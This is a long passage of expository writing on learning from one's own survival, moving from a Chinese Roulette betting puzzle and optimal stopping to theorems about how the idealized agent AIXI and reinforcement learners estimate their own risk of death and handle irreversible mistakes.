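A cat learns to avoid stoves by burning itself once, but in some games the first bad result ends play, so nobody still playing has had one. A writer on the forum LessWrong invented such a game, called Chinese Roulette, to argue that the anthropic shadow is real and not specific to death.

The player has a six-chamber revolver loaded with one to five bullets, but doesn't know how many. On each turn the player spins the cylinder and fires at an antique vase worth V. An empty chamber earns a reward of R, which the player keeps. A bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. Before any shot, the player may quit and take the vase home.

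If n chambers hold bullets, then on average n shots in every six hit the vase and 6 − n are empty. A player who never quits will therefore fire an average of (6 − n)/n empty shots before the one that ends the game. Playing on beats quitting if

R × (6 − n)/n > V

which rearranges to

n < 6R/(R + V)

If R and V are equal, the player should play on with one or two bullets in the gun and quit with four or five. With three, it makes no difference.

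### Updates and useful updates

The game's inventor argued that playing can't help anyone find out n, because a player who is still in the game after five shots must have seen five empty chambers whatever n is. Sober reasons the same way about the firing squad. Commenters gave the usual reply that still being in the game is itself evidence.

One commenter supposed that n is either 1 or 5, with equal probability. The first shot is empty five times in six if n is 1 and once in six if n is 5, so an empty shot moves the odds from even to 5 to 1 in favour of the safer gun. The chance that the next shot breaks the vase falls from 1/2 to 5/18. Like King with the deadly coin, the commenter reached this result by asking which plan earns the most. The expected winnings from firing once and then following some later plan are

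½R + ½ × (5/6 × W₁ + 1/6 × W₅)

where W₁ and W₅ are what the later plan earns on average if n is 1 or 5. The best later plan is the one that makes the bracket as large as possible. That is also the best plan for someone who is just starting a game in which the odds are 5 to 1.

The inventor replied that even if survival does change a player's beliefs, the player can't use the change. If the game is worth playing, the player would have played anyway. If it isn't, each empty shot makes the player more confident in a losing game, and the shot that would correct the mistake kills the player. Another commenter pointed out that a choice can stay the same while the belief behind it changes, and the inventor accepted this. The remaining dispute was whether survival can ever lead to a *useful* update, one that changes the player's choice.

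An agent can learn its own risk of death from surviving if the risk changes during the game. A commenter proposed that after each shot there is a 50% chance that somebody secretly adds a bullet, which stays in the gun. Suppose the gun starts with one bullet, the vase is worth $100 and each empty shot pays $95. Another shot is then worth firing if its chance of breaking the vase is below 95/195, or 48.7%.

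| Shot | Risk if survival is ignored | Risk by Bayes' rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 38.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 43.7% |
| 6 | 58.3% | 47.6% |
| 7 | 66.4% | 50.3% |

A player who ignores the evidence from their own survival counts the bullets that the coin flips would add on average, and quits after four shots. But players who have survived four shots tend to be the ones whose guns gained fewer bullets. A player who uses Bayes' rule to account for this finds that stopping after six is best, though it raises expected winnings by only about $3, from $229 to $232.

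The inventor was not persuaded and replied, also correctly, that such a player would stop after some number of rounds, but nothing learned during the game would affect that number.

### Why the player can plan everything in advance

A decision to stop can depend only on what the player has observed so far, as *Optimal Stopping and Applications* puts it in its formal definition of a stopping rule. In most games, different players see different things, so a rule has to cover many possible histories. In Chinese Roulette, a player who still has a choice after k shots has seen k empty chambers and nothing else. A strategy is therefore just a list of answers to the question "quit now?", one for each k, and only the first "yes" matters. Every strategy comes down to a number of shots after which to stop, which may be zero or infinity. (A player could pick the number at random, but that can't beat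 the best single number.)

The player can work out the best number before touching the gun. Let p(n) be the prior probability of n bullets and let q(n) = (6 − n)/6 be the chance that a shot is empty. Planning to stop after k + 1 shots instead of k changes the expected winnings by

Σ p(n) × q(n)ᵏ × [q(n) × (R + V) − V]

with the sum running over the possible values of n. The square bracket is the gain from one more shot for a given n. The weight in front of it, p(n) × q(n)ᵏ, is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of k empty shots, which is exactly what Bayes' rule uses. The player can't find the best stopping point without these weights, but can calculate all of them at the start.

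So the commenters and the inventor were each partly right. Survival can lead a player to choose differently from someone who kept using the original odds, but not to depart from a plan that was correct from the start.

The formula also shows that when the hazard is constant, each empty shot shifts weight towards guns with fewer bullets, so the chance that the next shot is empty can only rise. If one shot was worth firing, the next one is too, so the best plan is either never to fire or to keep firing indefinitely.

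What the player would learn by surviving can still affect the decision to begin. If the vase is worth $100, the reward is $80 and the prior on n is uniform from one to five, the first shot has an even chance of breaking the vase. Firing once and then quitting is therefore worth $90, less than the vase. Planning to stop after two shots is worth $95, after three $102, and never stopping $139. The first shot is a bad bet alone, but if the vase survives, the player can continue with a gun that is probably safer than average. Someone who assumed that the risk would stay at 1/2 on every shot would value never stopping at $80 and keep the vase.

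The inventor's own advice has this fault. The inventor takes the average number of bullets, three, and concludes that nobody who is fully ignorant of n should play if R is less than V. But the winnings averaged over the five possible guns are 1.74R, more than the average winnings from a gun with three bullets, because a gun with one bullet pays so well.

### When the stake or the danger grows

A player can have reason to quit even if the risk stays the same. In the burglar problem, which *Optimal Stopping and Applications* credits to Haggstrom (1966), a burglar keeps adding to a fortune but loses all of it if the police catch him. Suppose he has x so far, an average job brings in m, and each job carries a risk h of capture. One more job is worth doing if (1 − h)(x + m) is greater than x, which means that he should retire once x reaches

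m × (1 − h)/h

The *burglar problem* (2016) proves that a burglar can do no better than to stop once his total earnings reach a fixed amount. If the risk of being caught is 10% per job and an average job brings in $1,000, he should stop at $9,000. He learns nothing about the risk from the jobs he gets away with, and quits only because he has more to lose.

Pleskac (2004), in *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models*, had people play essentially the same game. In one version, a simulated pond held 64 red fish and one blue fish. Each red fish added five cents to the trip's earnings and went back into the pond, while the blue fish ended the trip and wiped out its earnings. The burglar's formula gives 64 casts as the best stopping point. When Pleskac asked the 71 participants how they had played the four versions of the game, 39 chose the description of setting a number of casts before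 each trip but sometimes departing from it on a whim. Participants could keep learning after they caught the blue fish, because each version lasted 30 trips.

A burglar who doesn't know the risk h might start with a uniform prior. After n safe jobs, his estimate of h falls to 1/(n + 2) and his retirement target rises to (n + 1)m. If every job brings in exactly m, he has nm, so he is always one job short of his target. If he plans from the start to stop after n jobs, his expected fortune is n/(n + 1) times m, which rises with every extra job but never reaches m. No number of jobs is therefore best, and if he never stops he is certain to end up with nothing. This happens because his prior gives weight to very small risks and because he follows a plan of always doing one more job, whose outcome he could have foreseen before his first burglary.

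An agent can also learn different things from survival at different times. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) model a planner who controls a quantity such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. They compare the planner to a skater moving onto thinner ice, except that the planner can't see the first crack, only the ice breaking. If the planner stops trying new levels, each year without a catastrophe makes it less probable that one is already on its way.

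In some of their cases, the best policy is to cut back sharply at first, to limit the damage from a disaster that may be coming. Later, if nothing has happened, the planner returns to the old level or goes beyond it. For a pandemic, this means a strict lockdown followed by rising infections. The planner could have drawn this whole path on the first day, because all it can observe before a catastrophe is that none has happened yet. An onlooker might still mistake the later change for a response to news.

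### Blanks and other harmless signals

Players can learn something during the game that they could not have planned for only if they can survive with different records. The inventor tried to arrange this in a second game, where three of the six chambers are always loaded but an unknown share b of the cartridges are blanks. A blank makes a noise, leaves the vase intact and pays nothing. An empty chamber still pays R.

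Players now survive with different numbers of blanks, but the inventor drew the wrong conclusion from them. Half of all shots land on an empty chamber whatever b is, so an empty chamber is no evidence about b, but a blank is evidence that blanks are common. With a uniform prior, the estimate of b after L blanks is (L + 1)/(L + 2), however many empty chambers there were. The inventor instead divided the likelihood by the chance of surviving each shot. With that method, one empty chamber lowers the estimate of b from 0.5 to 0.44, and a player who keeps finding only empty chambers should become steadily more worried. In the inventor's simulation, everyone whose first chamber was empty went home at once if the vase was worth more than about 1.8 times R.

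That correction suits outbreaks that researchers chose because they lasted, but nobody chose these players after seeing who survived. Finding an empty chamber rather than a blank suggests fewer blanks, but surviving the shot suggests more blanks, and the two effects cancel, as they did for Thomas's volcanoes.

The inventor defended the method by arguing that its estimate settles on the true value of b over a long game. This is true among survivors with a given b. But if half the cartridges are blanks, only about one player in 1.8 million survives 50 shots. Almost everyone who lasts that long has a bag with hardly any real bullets, and should believe that they do.

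A player who starts this second game and reasons correctly still never decides to quit, because each harmless result either lowers their estimate of the danger or leaves it unchanged. A near miss can persuade a player to stop only if it is evidence of danger. To create such near misses, we can return to a gun with either one or five loaded chambers, equally probable, and reload it before each shot from a bag in which half the cartridges are known to be blanks.

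| Result of the first shot | Chance with one loaded chamber | Chance with five | Odds on the safer gun afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty chamber | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 to 1 |
| Blank | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1 to 5 |
| Bullet | 1/12 | 5/12 | The game is over |

With a vase worth $100 and $30 for each empty chamber, the best strategy is to quit as soon as blanks outnumber empty chambers, which is worth about $167. A player who couldn't distinguish a blank from an empty chamber would do best never to quit, which is worth $156, so hearing the blanks is worth about $11. Quitting when blanks outnumber empty chambers lets 45% of players with the dangerous gun leave before the vase breaks, but it also makes 9% of those with the safer gun leave.

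Surviving a shot is still evidence, on average, that the gun is the safer one, because the dangerous gun is five times as likely to fire a bullet. The blanks help by distinguishing survivors who should be reassured from those who should not.

*Breakdowns*, an economics paper by Keller and Rady (2015), models the same kind of learning in firms that try out a new technology. The technology fails at either a high or a low rate, and each failure costs money but doesn't put any firm out of business. While nothing fails, the firms grow more confident and move further from the point at which they would give up. If a good technology never fails, one breakdown proves that this one is bad, and all the firms should switch back permanently. If a good technology sometimes fails too, it may take several breakdowns to justify switching. Keller and Rady give the example of lithium-ion aircraft batteries.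 After a series of incidents in which these batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to an older type for its A350.

Airbus learned from fires on another company's aircraft, and a player of Chinese Roulette can likewise learn as much from a rival's loss as from a blank. If two players have identically loaded guns, with either one bullet or five, and the first player's opening shot breaks the vase, the second should think five bullets five times as probable as one. The firms in Keller and Rady's model are more willing to try the new machine when others are trying it too, partly because they can watch what happens to the others. A warning from a mentor who knows the gun would also inform the player.

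### Players who did not choose to start

All this assumes that the player could refuse the first shot. One commenter pointed out that people often cannot choose the dangers they live with, and that survival can then be useful evidence even if it is all they observe.

In the original game, one and five bullets are equally probable, the vase is worth $100 and the reward is $30. Playing on is worth $150 if there is one bullet and $6 if there are five, an average of $78, so the player should quit. If somebody forces the player to fire once and the chamber is empty, the odds become 5 to 1 that the gun has one bullet. Playing on is then worth $126, so the player should keep playing. A player who was free to choose could never have learned this, because they would have quit before the first shot. Dynomight's dinner guests also have to fire the first shot, so they are in the same position as the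 forced player.

*Learning Russian Roulette* gives an extreme example of this kind of learning. You remember surviving many rounds of Russian roulette, while other people died in about one in six of theirs. Someone offers you a dollar to play again. The post compares the ordinary view, that you face the same 1 in 6 risk as everyone else, with the hypothesis that you alone always survive. Each round you survive favours the second hypothesis by 6 to 5. Other players' deaths don't count against it, because both hypotheses predict them. If you initially gave the second hypothesis a one-in-a-billion chance, the two become about equally probable after 114 rounds, and the dollar becomes worth taking after 193 if you value your life at $10 million.

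The post's author thought that you should still refuse, and was troubled that the formal theories disagreed. Several commenters replied that nobody with sensible beliefs would have played the first few rounds for a dollar, so a person could hardly reach this position by choice. For someone forced to play 193 times, the calculation is correct if those are the only two hypotheses, but in practice they never would be. A false memory or a faulty gun is a far more probable explanation than a charmed life, and the player could check the gun by firing it at a wall.

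## What an ideal learning agent comes to believe about its own death

A roulette player has only a few possible guns to consider, but an agent with no such list would have to consider every kind of world it might be in, including worlds that could kill it in ways nobody has thought of. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent that does this, called *AIXI*. No computer could run it, but its definition is exact, so people can prove theorems about what it would come to believe. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it the "best understood formal asymptotic limit of machine intelligence", but notes a significant gap between the theory and today's AI.

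At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept* from its environment, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It aims for the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it starts with a hypothesis for every environment a computer program could generate. Each hypothesis gives probabilities for the next percept, given the history so far and AIXI's latest action. The prior weight of a hypothesis is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple environments. After every percept, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

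Some of these programs stop producing percepts, for example because they get stuck in an endless loop. Nobody can remove them all from the list, because no algorithm can tell which programs will keep producing percepts forever. A program that can stop might produce one percept with probability 0.6, another with probability 0.3, and none with probability 0.1. Mathematicians use the term *semimeasure* for probabilities that may add up to less than one.

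### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed treating the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. If ν is an environment, h the history and a the action, the chance of death at that step is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

with the sum running over all possible percepts e. The definition suits AIXI because AIXI is just a rule for choosing an action after a history that ends in a percept. If no percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on and the agent never acts again.

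Another way to model death is as a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) also treats a physical agent's death as a state that the agent stays in no matter what it does.

Martin and colleagues proved that the two models lead to the same behaviour if the reward in the trap is zero. We can turn the first model into the second by adding a "death percept" that carries no reward and repeats forever once it has appeared. We give it the missing 10% of probability, so the probabilities add up to one. Every plan has the same expected reward as before, because the new terms in the sum are all zero.

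Death has a fixed value of zero even if all the other rewards change. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, but here it can. When rewards run from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than death, but if we subtract 1 from every reward, nothing is better. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment and receives only negative rewards will choose certain death whenever it can.

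The equivalence also depends on counting the rewards that an agent earns before it dies. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out that another published definition counts only futures in which the agent lives forever. Under that definition, if every plan carried the same risk of death at every step, every plan would have a value of zero.

### Each survived risk favours the safe twin

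Suppose the true environment sometimes kills the agent. This environment has a *safe twin*, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. We get the twin's probabilities by dividing each true percept probability by their total. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, with a 0.1 chance of death, the twin's are 2/3 and 1/3. If a computer can calculate the true probabilities, it can also calculate the twin's, so both environments are on AIXI's list.

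Martin and colleagues first considered a safe environment. AIXI's estimated chance of death starts above zero even there, because under some of its hypotheses, percepts stop. Each percept that arrives counts against those hypotheses, and the estimate goes to zero (their Theorem 9).

Theorem 10 is about a risky environment. When a percept arrives, the safe twin had given it a higher probability than the true environment had, by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of the true environment against its twin by 1 − L, which is the chance of surviving that step. These odds can never rise while the agent is alive, and they fall every time it survives a real risk. After a long run they equal

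prior odds × chance of surviving the whole run

Surviving one step with a 90% risk of death shifts the odds about as much as surviving 22 steps with a 10% risk. Only the agent's death could shift the odds the other way.

Theorem 11 concerns AIXI's overall estimate of its chance of dying on the next step, which combines all its hypotheses. This estimate goes to zero as the number of steps grows, "regardless of the true death-probability". The proof uses a standard result that, in an environment that never kills, the expected squares of AIXI's prediction errors add up to at most K × ln 2, where K is again the length of the shortest program for the environment. Martin and colleagues applied this to the safe twin. Because the total is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors shrink to zero, and AIXI's predictions approach those of an environment in which nobody dies.

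AIXI can take a long time to reach this limit. If the twin's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the squared errors may add up to 693, so AIXI could be off by more than 0.1 on as many as 69,300 steps.

AIXI also includes hypotheses of the kind that Popper worried about, such as one in which the world ends just after the millionth step. Surviving the first 999,999 steps is no evidence against it. But the prior weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most one, so only a few of the possible end dates can have much weight. The estimated risk of death need not fall smoothly, because a program that ends the world after exactly 1,000,000 steps is shorter than one that ends it after a seven-digit number with no pattern. AIXI would therefore assign a slightly higher probability to death at the millionth step than at most of the steps around it.

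### A hundred survived steps

To see how large these shifts can be, suppose an agent considers only two possible environments. One has a 10% risk of death at every step, and the other is identical but without that risk. The agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it is in the risky one.

| Steps survived | Odds, risky to safe | Estimated chance of dying on the next step | Chance of surviving this long if the hazard is real |
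| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 9.9% | 1 |
| 10 | 35 to 1 | 9.7% | 35% |
| 25 | 7 to 1 | 8.8% | 7% |
| 50 | 1 to 2 | 3.4% | 1 in 194 |
| 100 | 1 to 380 | 0.026% | 1 in 38,000 |

An agent that has survived 100 steps estimates its chance of dying on the next step at about 1 in 3,800, even when the true chance is 1 in 10. Martin and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect.

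But a spectator who started with the same odds would also be at 1 to 380 after 100 steps, as with the bystander at the firing squad. So would an agent whose hypotheses include death as an explicit percept and assign probabilities that sum to one.

The agent is making a correct update in a rare case. At odds of 99 to 1, 990,000 out of a million agents face the hazard and 10,000 are safe. After 100 steps, about 26 of the agents facing the hazard are still alive, along with all 10,000 safe ones. Two or three of these survivors will die on the next step, which matches the estimate of 1 in 3,800. As in the deadly coin game, the survivors are calibrated as a group, even though the 26 greatly underestimate their risk.

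Errors this large are also rare among agents that face the hazard. About half of them die within seven steps, while their estimate is still around 9.8%. An agent has to survive 44 steps before it thinks the safe twin more probable, and only 1 in 103 survives that long. In general, an agent that starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the truth has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever favouring the twin.

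A worse prior misleads far more agents. Agents that start at even odds consider the twin twice as probable as the truth after seven safe steps, and 48% of those facing the hazard survive that long. AIXI's prior odds depend on the lengths of the two programs, and the safe one may well be shorter because it doesn't have to specify a hazard.

### What "with probability 1" covers

Martin and colleagues state that AIXI's estimate goes to zero with probability 1 in the risky environment. But an agent with a 10% chance of dying at every step has zero chance of living forever, so it is unclear which agent would hold this estimate.

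The proof adds up AIXI's expected errors over all future steps in the risky environment and shows that the total is no larger than in the safe twin. In the risky environment, an error at step t counts only if the agent is still alive to make it, so its weight is 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. These weights add up to 10, so the total is finite for any method of prediction, including one that is always wrong. We therefore can't infer from it whether AIXI has learned.

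The bound is informative only in the safe twin, where the agent lives forever. For a constant hazard, the theorem therefore shows only that the agent's estimate would go to zero if it kept surviving. It doesn't imply that agents in dangerous worlds usually end up believing they are safe, because they usually die before their estimates fall that far.

Some risky environments give agents a chance of living forever. If the hazard is 10% at the first step, 1% at the second, 0.1% at the third and so on, about 89% of agents never die. Their estimates of the hazard go to zero, as does the true hazard. More generally, an agent has a real chance of living forever only if its hazard falls toward zero quickly enough. So whenever the theorem covers more than a negligible share of agents, the estimates of those it covers are right in the long run.

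A theorem by Meulemans and colleagues seems to contradict Theorem 11. They show that the predictions of an agent like AIXI almost surely approach those of the true environment, including its missing probability. With a constant hazard of 10%, the agent's estimated chance of death would have to approach 10% by their theorem and zero by Theorem 11.

The two theorems are compatible because "almost surely", as Meulemans and colleagues define it, also covers sequences that stop. An agent with a constant hazard eventually dies. After that, AIXI's hypotheses match the true environment exactly, since both rule out further percepts. The theorems could conflict only for an agent that survived a constant hazard forever, which has probability zero.

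### The cliff

AIXI stops believing in a danger only by exposing itself to that danger and surviving. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an environment where AIXI can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. AIXI never jumps, so the true environment and a version of it without death predict the same percepts. The chance of surviving each step is 1 under both, so the odds AIXI assigns between them never change.

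After a million steps, AIXI is almost certain that it will survive the actions it is going to take, but its belief that the cliff may be deadly is as strong as it was at the start. Martin and colleagues describe AIXI as learning "that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal".

Whether AIXI stays away from the edge depends on its prior. Every percept that could follow a jump has probability zero in the true environment, so there is nothing to rescale, and the safe twin could have anything at the bottom of the cliff. Suppose one twin has a reward there that makes jumping worth 1, while jumping is worth 0 in the true environment and staying on top is worth 0.5 in both. If AIXI considers only these two possibilities, it stays as long as it thinks the cliff is more likely than not to be deadly, but jumps on the first step and dies if it thinks the twin is more probable.

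Mistaken fears last just as long. If the drop is harmless but AIXI starts out 60% sure that it is fatal, it never jumps and so never finds out. Meulemans and colleagues describe a more extreme case, Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which convinces AIXI that any departure from one particular way of behaving will bring zero reward forever. AIXI therefore never tries anything else, and nothing corrects the belief. This is one reason researchers add deliberate exploration to such agents.

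Any real system could only approximate AIXI, and the approximation would have a similar blind spot. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studied models trained to imitate an ideal mixture of hypotheses, using data from an agent that behaved in a certain way. Even a perfect training result does not constrain a model's predictions about actions that never appear in the data. A planner tends to favour options its model is too optimistic about, so an approximate AIXI might jump where the ideal one would not.

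For actions that do appear in the data, Suwandi proved a limit on the errors. The limit is looser if the agent's actual world had a low prior weight or if the agent takes an action much more often than it occurs in the training data. For example, if the world's prior weight was 1 in 1,000 and the agent gets into some situation 100 times as often as in training, the errors could be up to 100,000 times as large as the training error suggests. Suwandi also showed that an increase of roughly this size is unavoidable for infinitely many environments. A good average score in training is therefore weak evidence that a model is right about a rare and deadly situation.

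### Missing probability as ignorance

The argument for interpreting missing probability as a chance of death is that AIXI stops when its percepts stop. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replied that a program may stop producing predictions because it is a poor predictor. AIXI considers such programs only because no algorithm can exclude them. They knew of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

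They suggest that the missing probability could instead represent complete ignorance. On this reading, if 10% is missing, that 10% could belong to any of the possible futures, in any proportions. The agent then needs a rule for acting when it doesn't know the probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, in which the agent assumes that the missing share belongs to the worst possible future.

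If zero is the lowest possible reward, the change makes no difference, because the worst future then has zero reward forever, which is the same as the death state. To separate the two readings, Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but half the time no percept arrives and the interaction ends. A reward at the first step counts for half its value, and this weight halves with each later step.

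An agent that always takes the safe action earns 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1 in total. If the missing probability is death, an agent that always takes the risky action earns

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2/3

so the safe action is better. If the missing probability is ignorance, the agent has to consider the worst way in which things could continue. Rewards in this environment are never below 1, so even the worst future pays 1 at every step, which is worth 1 in total. The risky action adds another 1 at each step for which a percept arrives, worth 1/3. The total is 4/3, and the risky action is now better than the safe one.

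An agent that mistook death for ignorance would therefore keep choosing an action that kills it half the time. The ranking also depends on which rewards are listed as possible. If the list included zero, the pessimistic value of the risky action would drop back to 2/3, even though no action ever gives a reward of zero.

The ignorance reading has an advantage when rewards are negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward also makes the worst possible future worse, so missing probability never becomes attractive and the agent no longer seeks death. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They suggest it might be better to look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities so they add up to one.

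The arithmetic of Theorems 10 and 11 is the same on either reading, but on the ignorance reading it does not describe danger. As AIXI survives, it discards programs that stopped predicting too early, and those programs may have had nothing to do with death. To represent a real danger, a hypothesis would need an explicit death percept. An agent would then learn from survival exactly as before, and 100 steps without a death percept would still take the odds on a 10% hazard from 99 to 1 in favor to about 380 to 1 against. The choice of reading can therefore change what the agent should do in the perilous environment without changing what it should learn from surviving a known 10% hazard.

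Nobody has settled the question. Suwandi avoids it by assuming that probabilities add up to one, and notes that extending the results to semimeasures would require choosing between the two readings.

### Agents inside the world they are learning about

AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. AIXI can consider that its percepts might end, as a game can stop, but not that an event might overwrite the rule by which it chooses its actions, since a game can't change its player. A physical agent, however, can lose part of its memory or malfunction, and may do itself a lot of harm before it dies.

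An obvious fix is to let a single program generate both the agent's actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI* and show that it can fail to learn even a simple environment in which each percept copies the last action. It fails only if its sequence of actions is too irregular for any computer program to produce, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

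They also show that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. This is awkward if the missing probability represents the agent's chance of death, because rescaling removes that chance. The guarantee also holds only if the agent never stops receiving percepts.

Meulemans and colleagues instead study agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent can die if the environment fails to produce a percept or if its own program fails to produce an action. Because the agent is uncertain about its own program, it treats its own actions as evidence about what kind of world it is in. This can make an untested fear even harder to escape, since the agent may take trying something new as a sign that it lives in a bad world. Their stated requirements for a theory of such agents leave out the possibility that the environment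 modifies an agent's program, so the model does not cover partial damage.

The theorems about AIXI also assume that the true environment is on the agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this fails if the world contains another AIXI, because no computer program could generate such a world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) notes that an environment always has a greater capacity than any agent inside it. A real agent therefore can't store a complete model of its own world, let alone of every computable world. Both the true environment and its safe twin may be missing from the agent's list, so it has to choose among simpler models that are all wrong to some degree.

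Physical agents often get some warning. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* describes how an agent's surroundings can damage its sensors or moving parts, making it less likely to survive. Such damage is a near miss the agent can observe, and good evidence against the hypothesis that nothing ever goes wrong. But it doesn't help the agent distinguish the true environment from its safe twin, which produces the same injuries in the same proportions and never kills. A broken sensor shifts the odds between those two by the same factor of 1 − L as an uneventful step with the same hazard. The agent has to rely on its prior to doubt that a world could injure it so often and never kill it.

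## Reinforcement learning where some mistakes are irreversible

AIXI stays away from a cliff only if its prior already suggests that the fall would be deadly. Most learning programs start without that information and learn by trying things. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. To learn, it has to *explore* by taking actions whose results it can't yet predict.

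Researchers measure how much reward an agent loses by learning as *regret*, the reward that the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would have earned minus the reward the agent earns on average. Suppose one slot machine pays a coin two times in three and another pays one time in three. An agent that tries each machine 100 times and then sticks to the better one loses about 33 coins by exploring, whether it plays 1,000 rounds or a million. Its average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Regret with this property is called *sublinear*, and achieving it is the usual standard of success.

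### Two doors

Suppose the agent must choose between two doors without knowing which is fatal. It earns a coin every round forever if it opens the safe door, and dies and earns nothing more if it opens the other. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is pT if the left door is fatal and (1 − p)T if the right door is. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Over a million rounds, any agent therefore loses at least half a million coins on average in one of the two cases.

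*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of environments, identical except that the safe and fatal actions are swapped. No algorithm can learn which environment it is in, because the observation that would distinguish them comes too late to help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

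Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every state, or that somebody resets it after each attempt. Another approach compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent behind the fatal door is judged to be doing as well as it can. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret by such standards across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

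Resets let an agent recover from death, but its total losses can still be large. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) describes an agent that can earn a reward of H in each episode only if its first action is valid. An invalid action sends it to a "cemetery" state for the rest of the episode. In the hardest case, any learner's regret after T episodes is at least H/4 × min(T, d − 1), where d − 1 is the number of possible first actions. If exactly one of 100 actions is valid and the agent tries them one by one, it wastes 49.5 episodes on average. Without resets, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of surviving its first choice.

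### Why thorough exploration leads to ruin

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that asymptotic optimality is dangerous, even though it is a much weaker standard than low regret. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Neither early disasters nor being stuck in a trap disqualifies it.

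The theorem's one assumption about the agent's actual environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven", is that no course of action leads to almost perfect rewards forever. Suppose the agent keeps having the chance to press a red button but presses it only ten times. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly until the eleventh press, then gives perfect rewards forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. It therefore never gets the perfect rewards in the second environment and isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal everywhere must therefore press the button infinitely many times.

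The same argument applies to anything else the agent keeps having the chance to do. If one of those things destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which goes to zero as n grows. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, 37% of agents survive 1,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 survive 10,000.

The agent can escape destruction only if it stops having chances to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *incapacitated*, since an agent in the real world that could find no way to destroy itself would have lost most of its other abilities too. That is reasonable for a person or an autopilot, but less convincing for a program that keeps making more backup copies of itself, because its risk per attempt could fall towards zero while it remained just as capable.

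An agent can ruin itself this way even if it knows exactly how often the button kills. It presses because it can never rule out heaven, and the guarantee covers the environments in which heaven is real. In *Thompson sampling*, one of the methods the theorem covers, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. A hypothesis that puts heaven at the bottom of a cliff loses no support while the agent stays on top, so the agent eventually picks it and jumps.

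One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though he might be missing out on flying for the rest of his life. AIXI can also choose not to try something that might turn out well. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the time never comes. With later rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. This is a reasonable choice, even though it means the agent is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment.

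### A fear that nothing corrects

An agent can also stop exploring for no good reason. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however bad. The construction starts with an ordinary mixture of environments and adds a "hell" environment that is identical to the mixture until the agent departs from the chosen policy, after which every reward is zero.

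Suppose the odds on the hell environment are 1 to ε at the start. As at the cliff, the odds don't change while the agent avoids what it fears. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying is worth at most

ε/(1 + ε)

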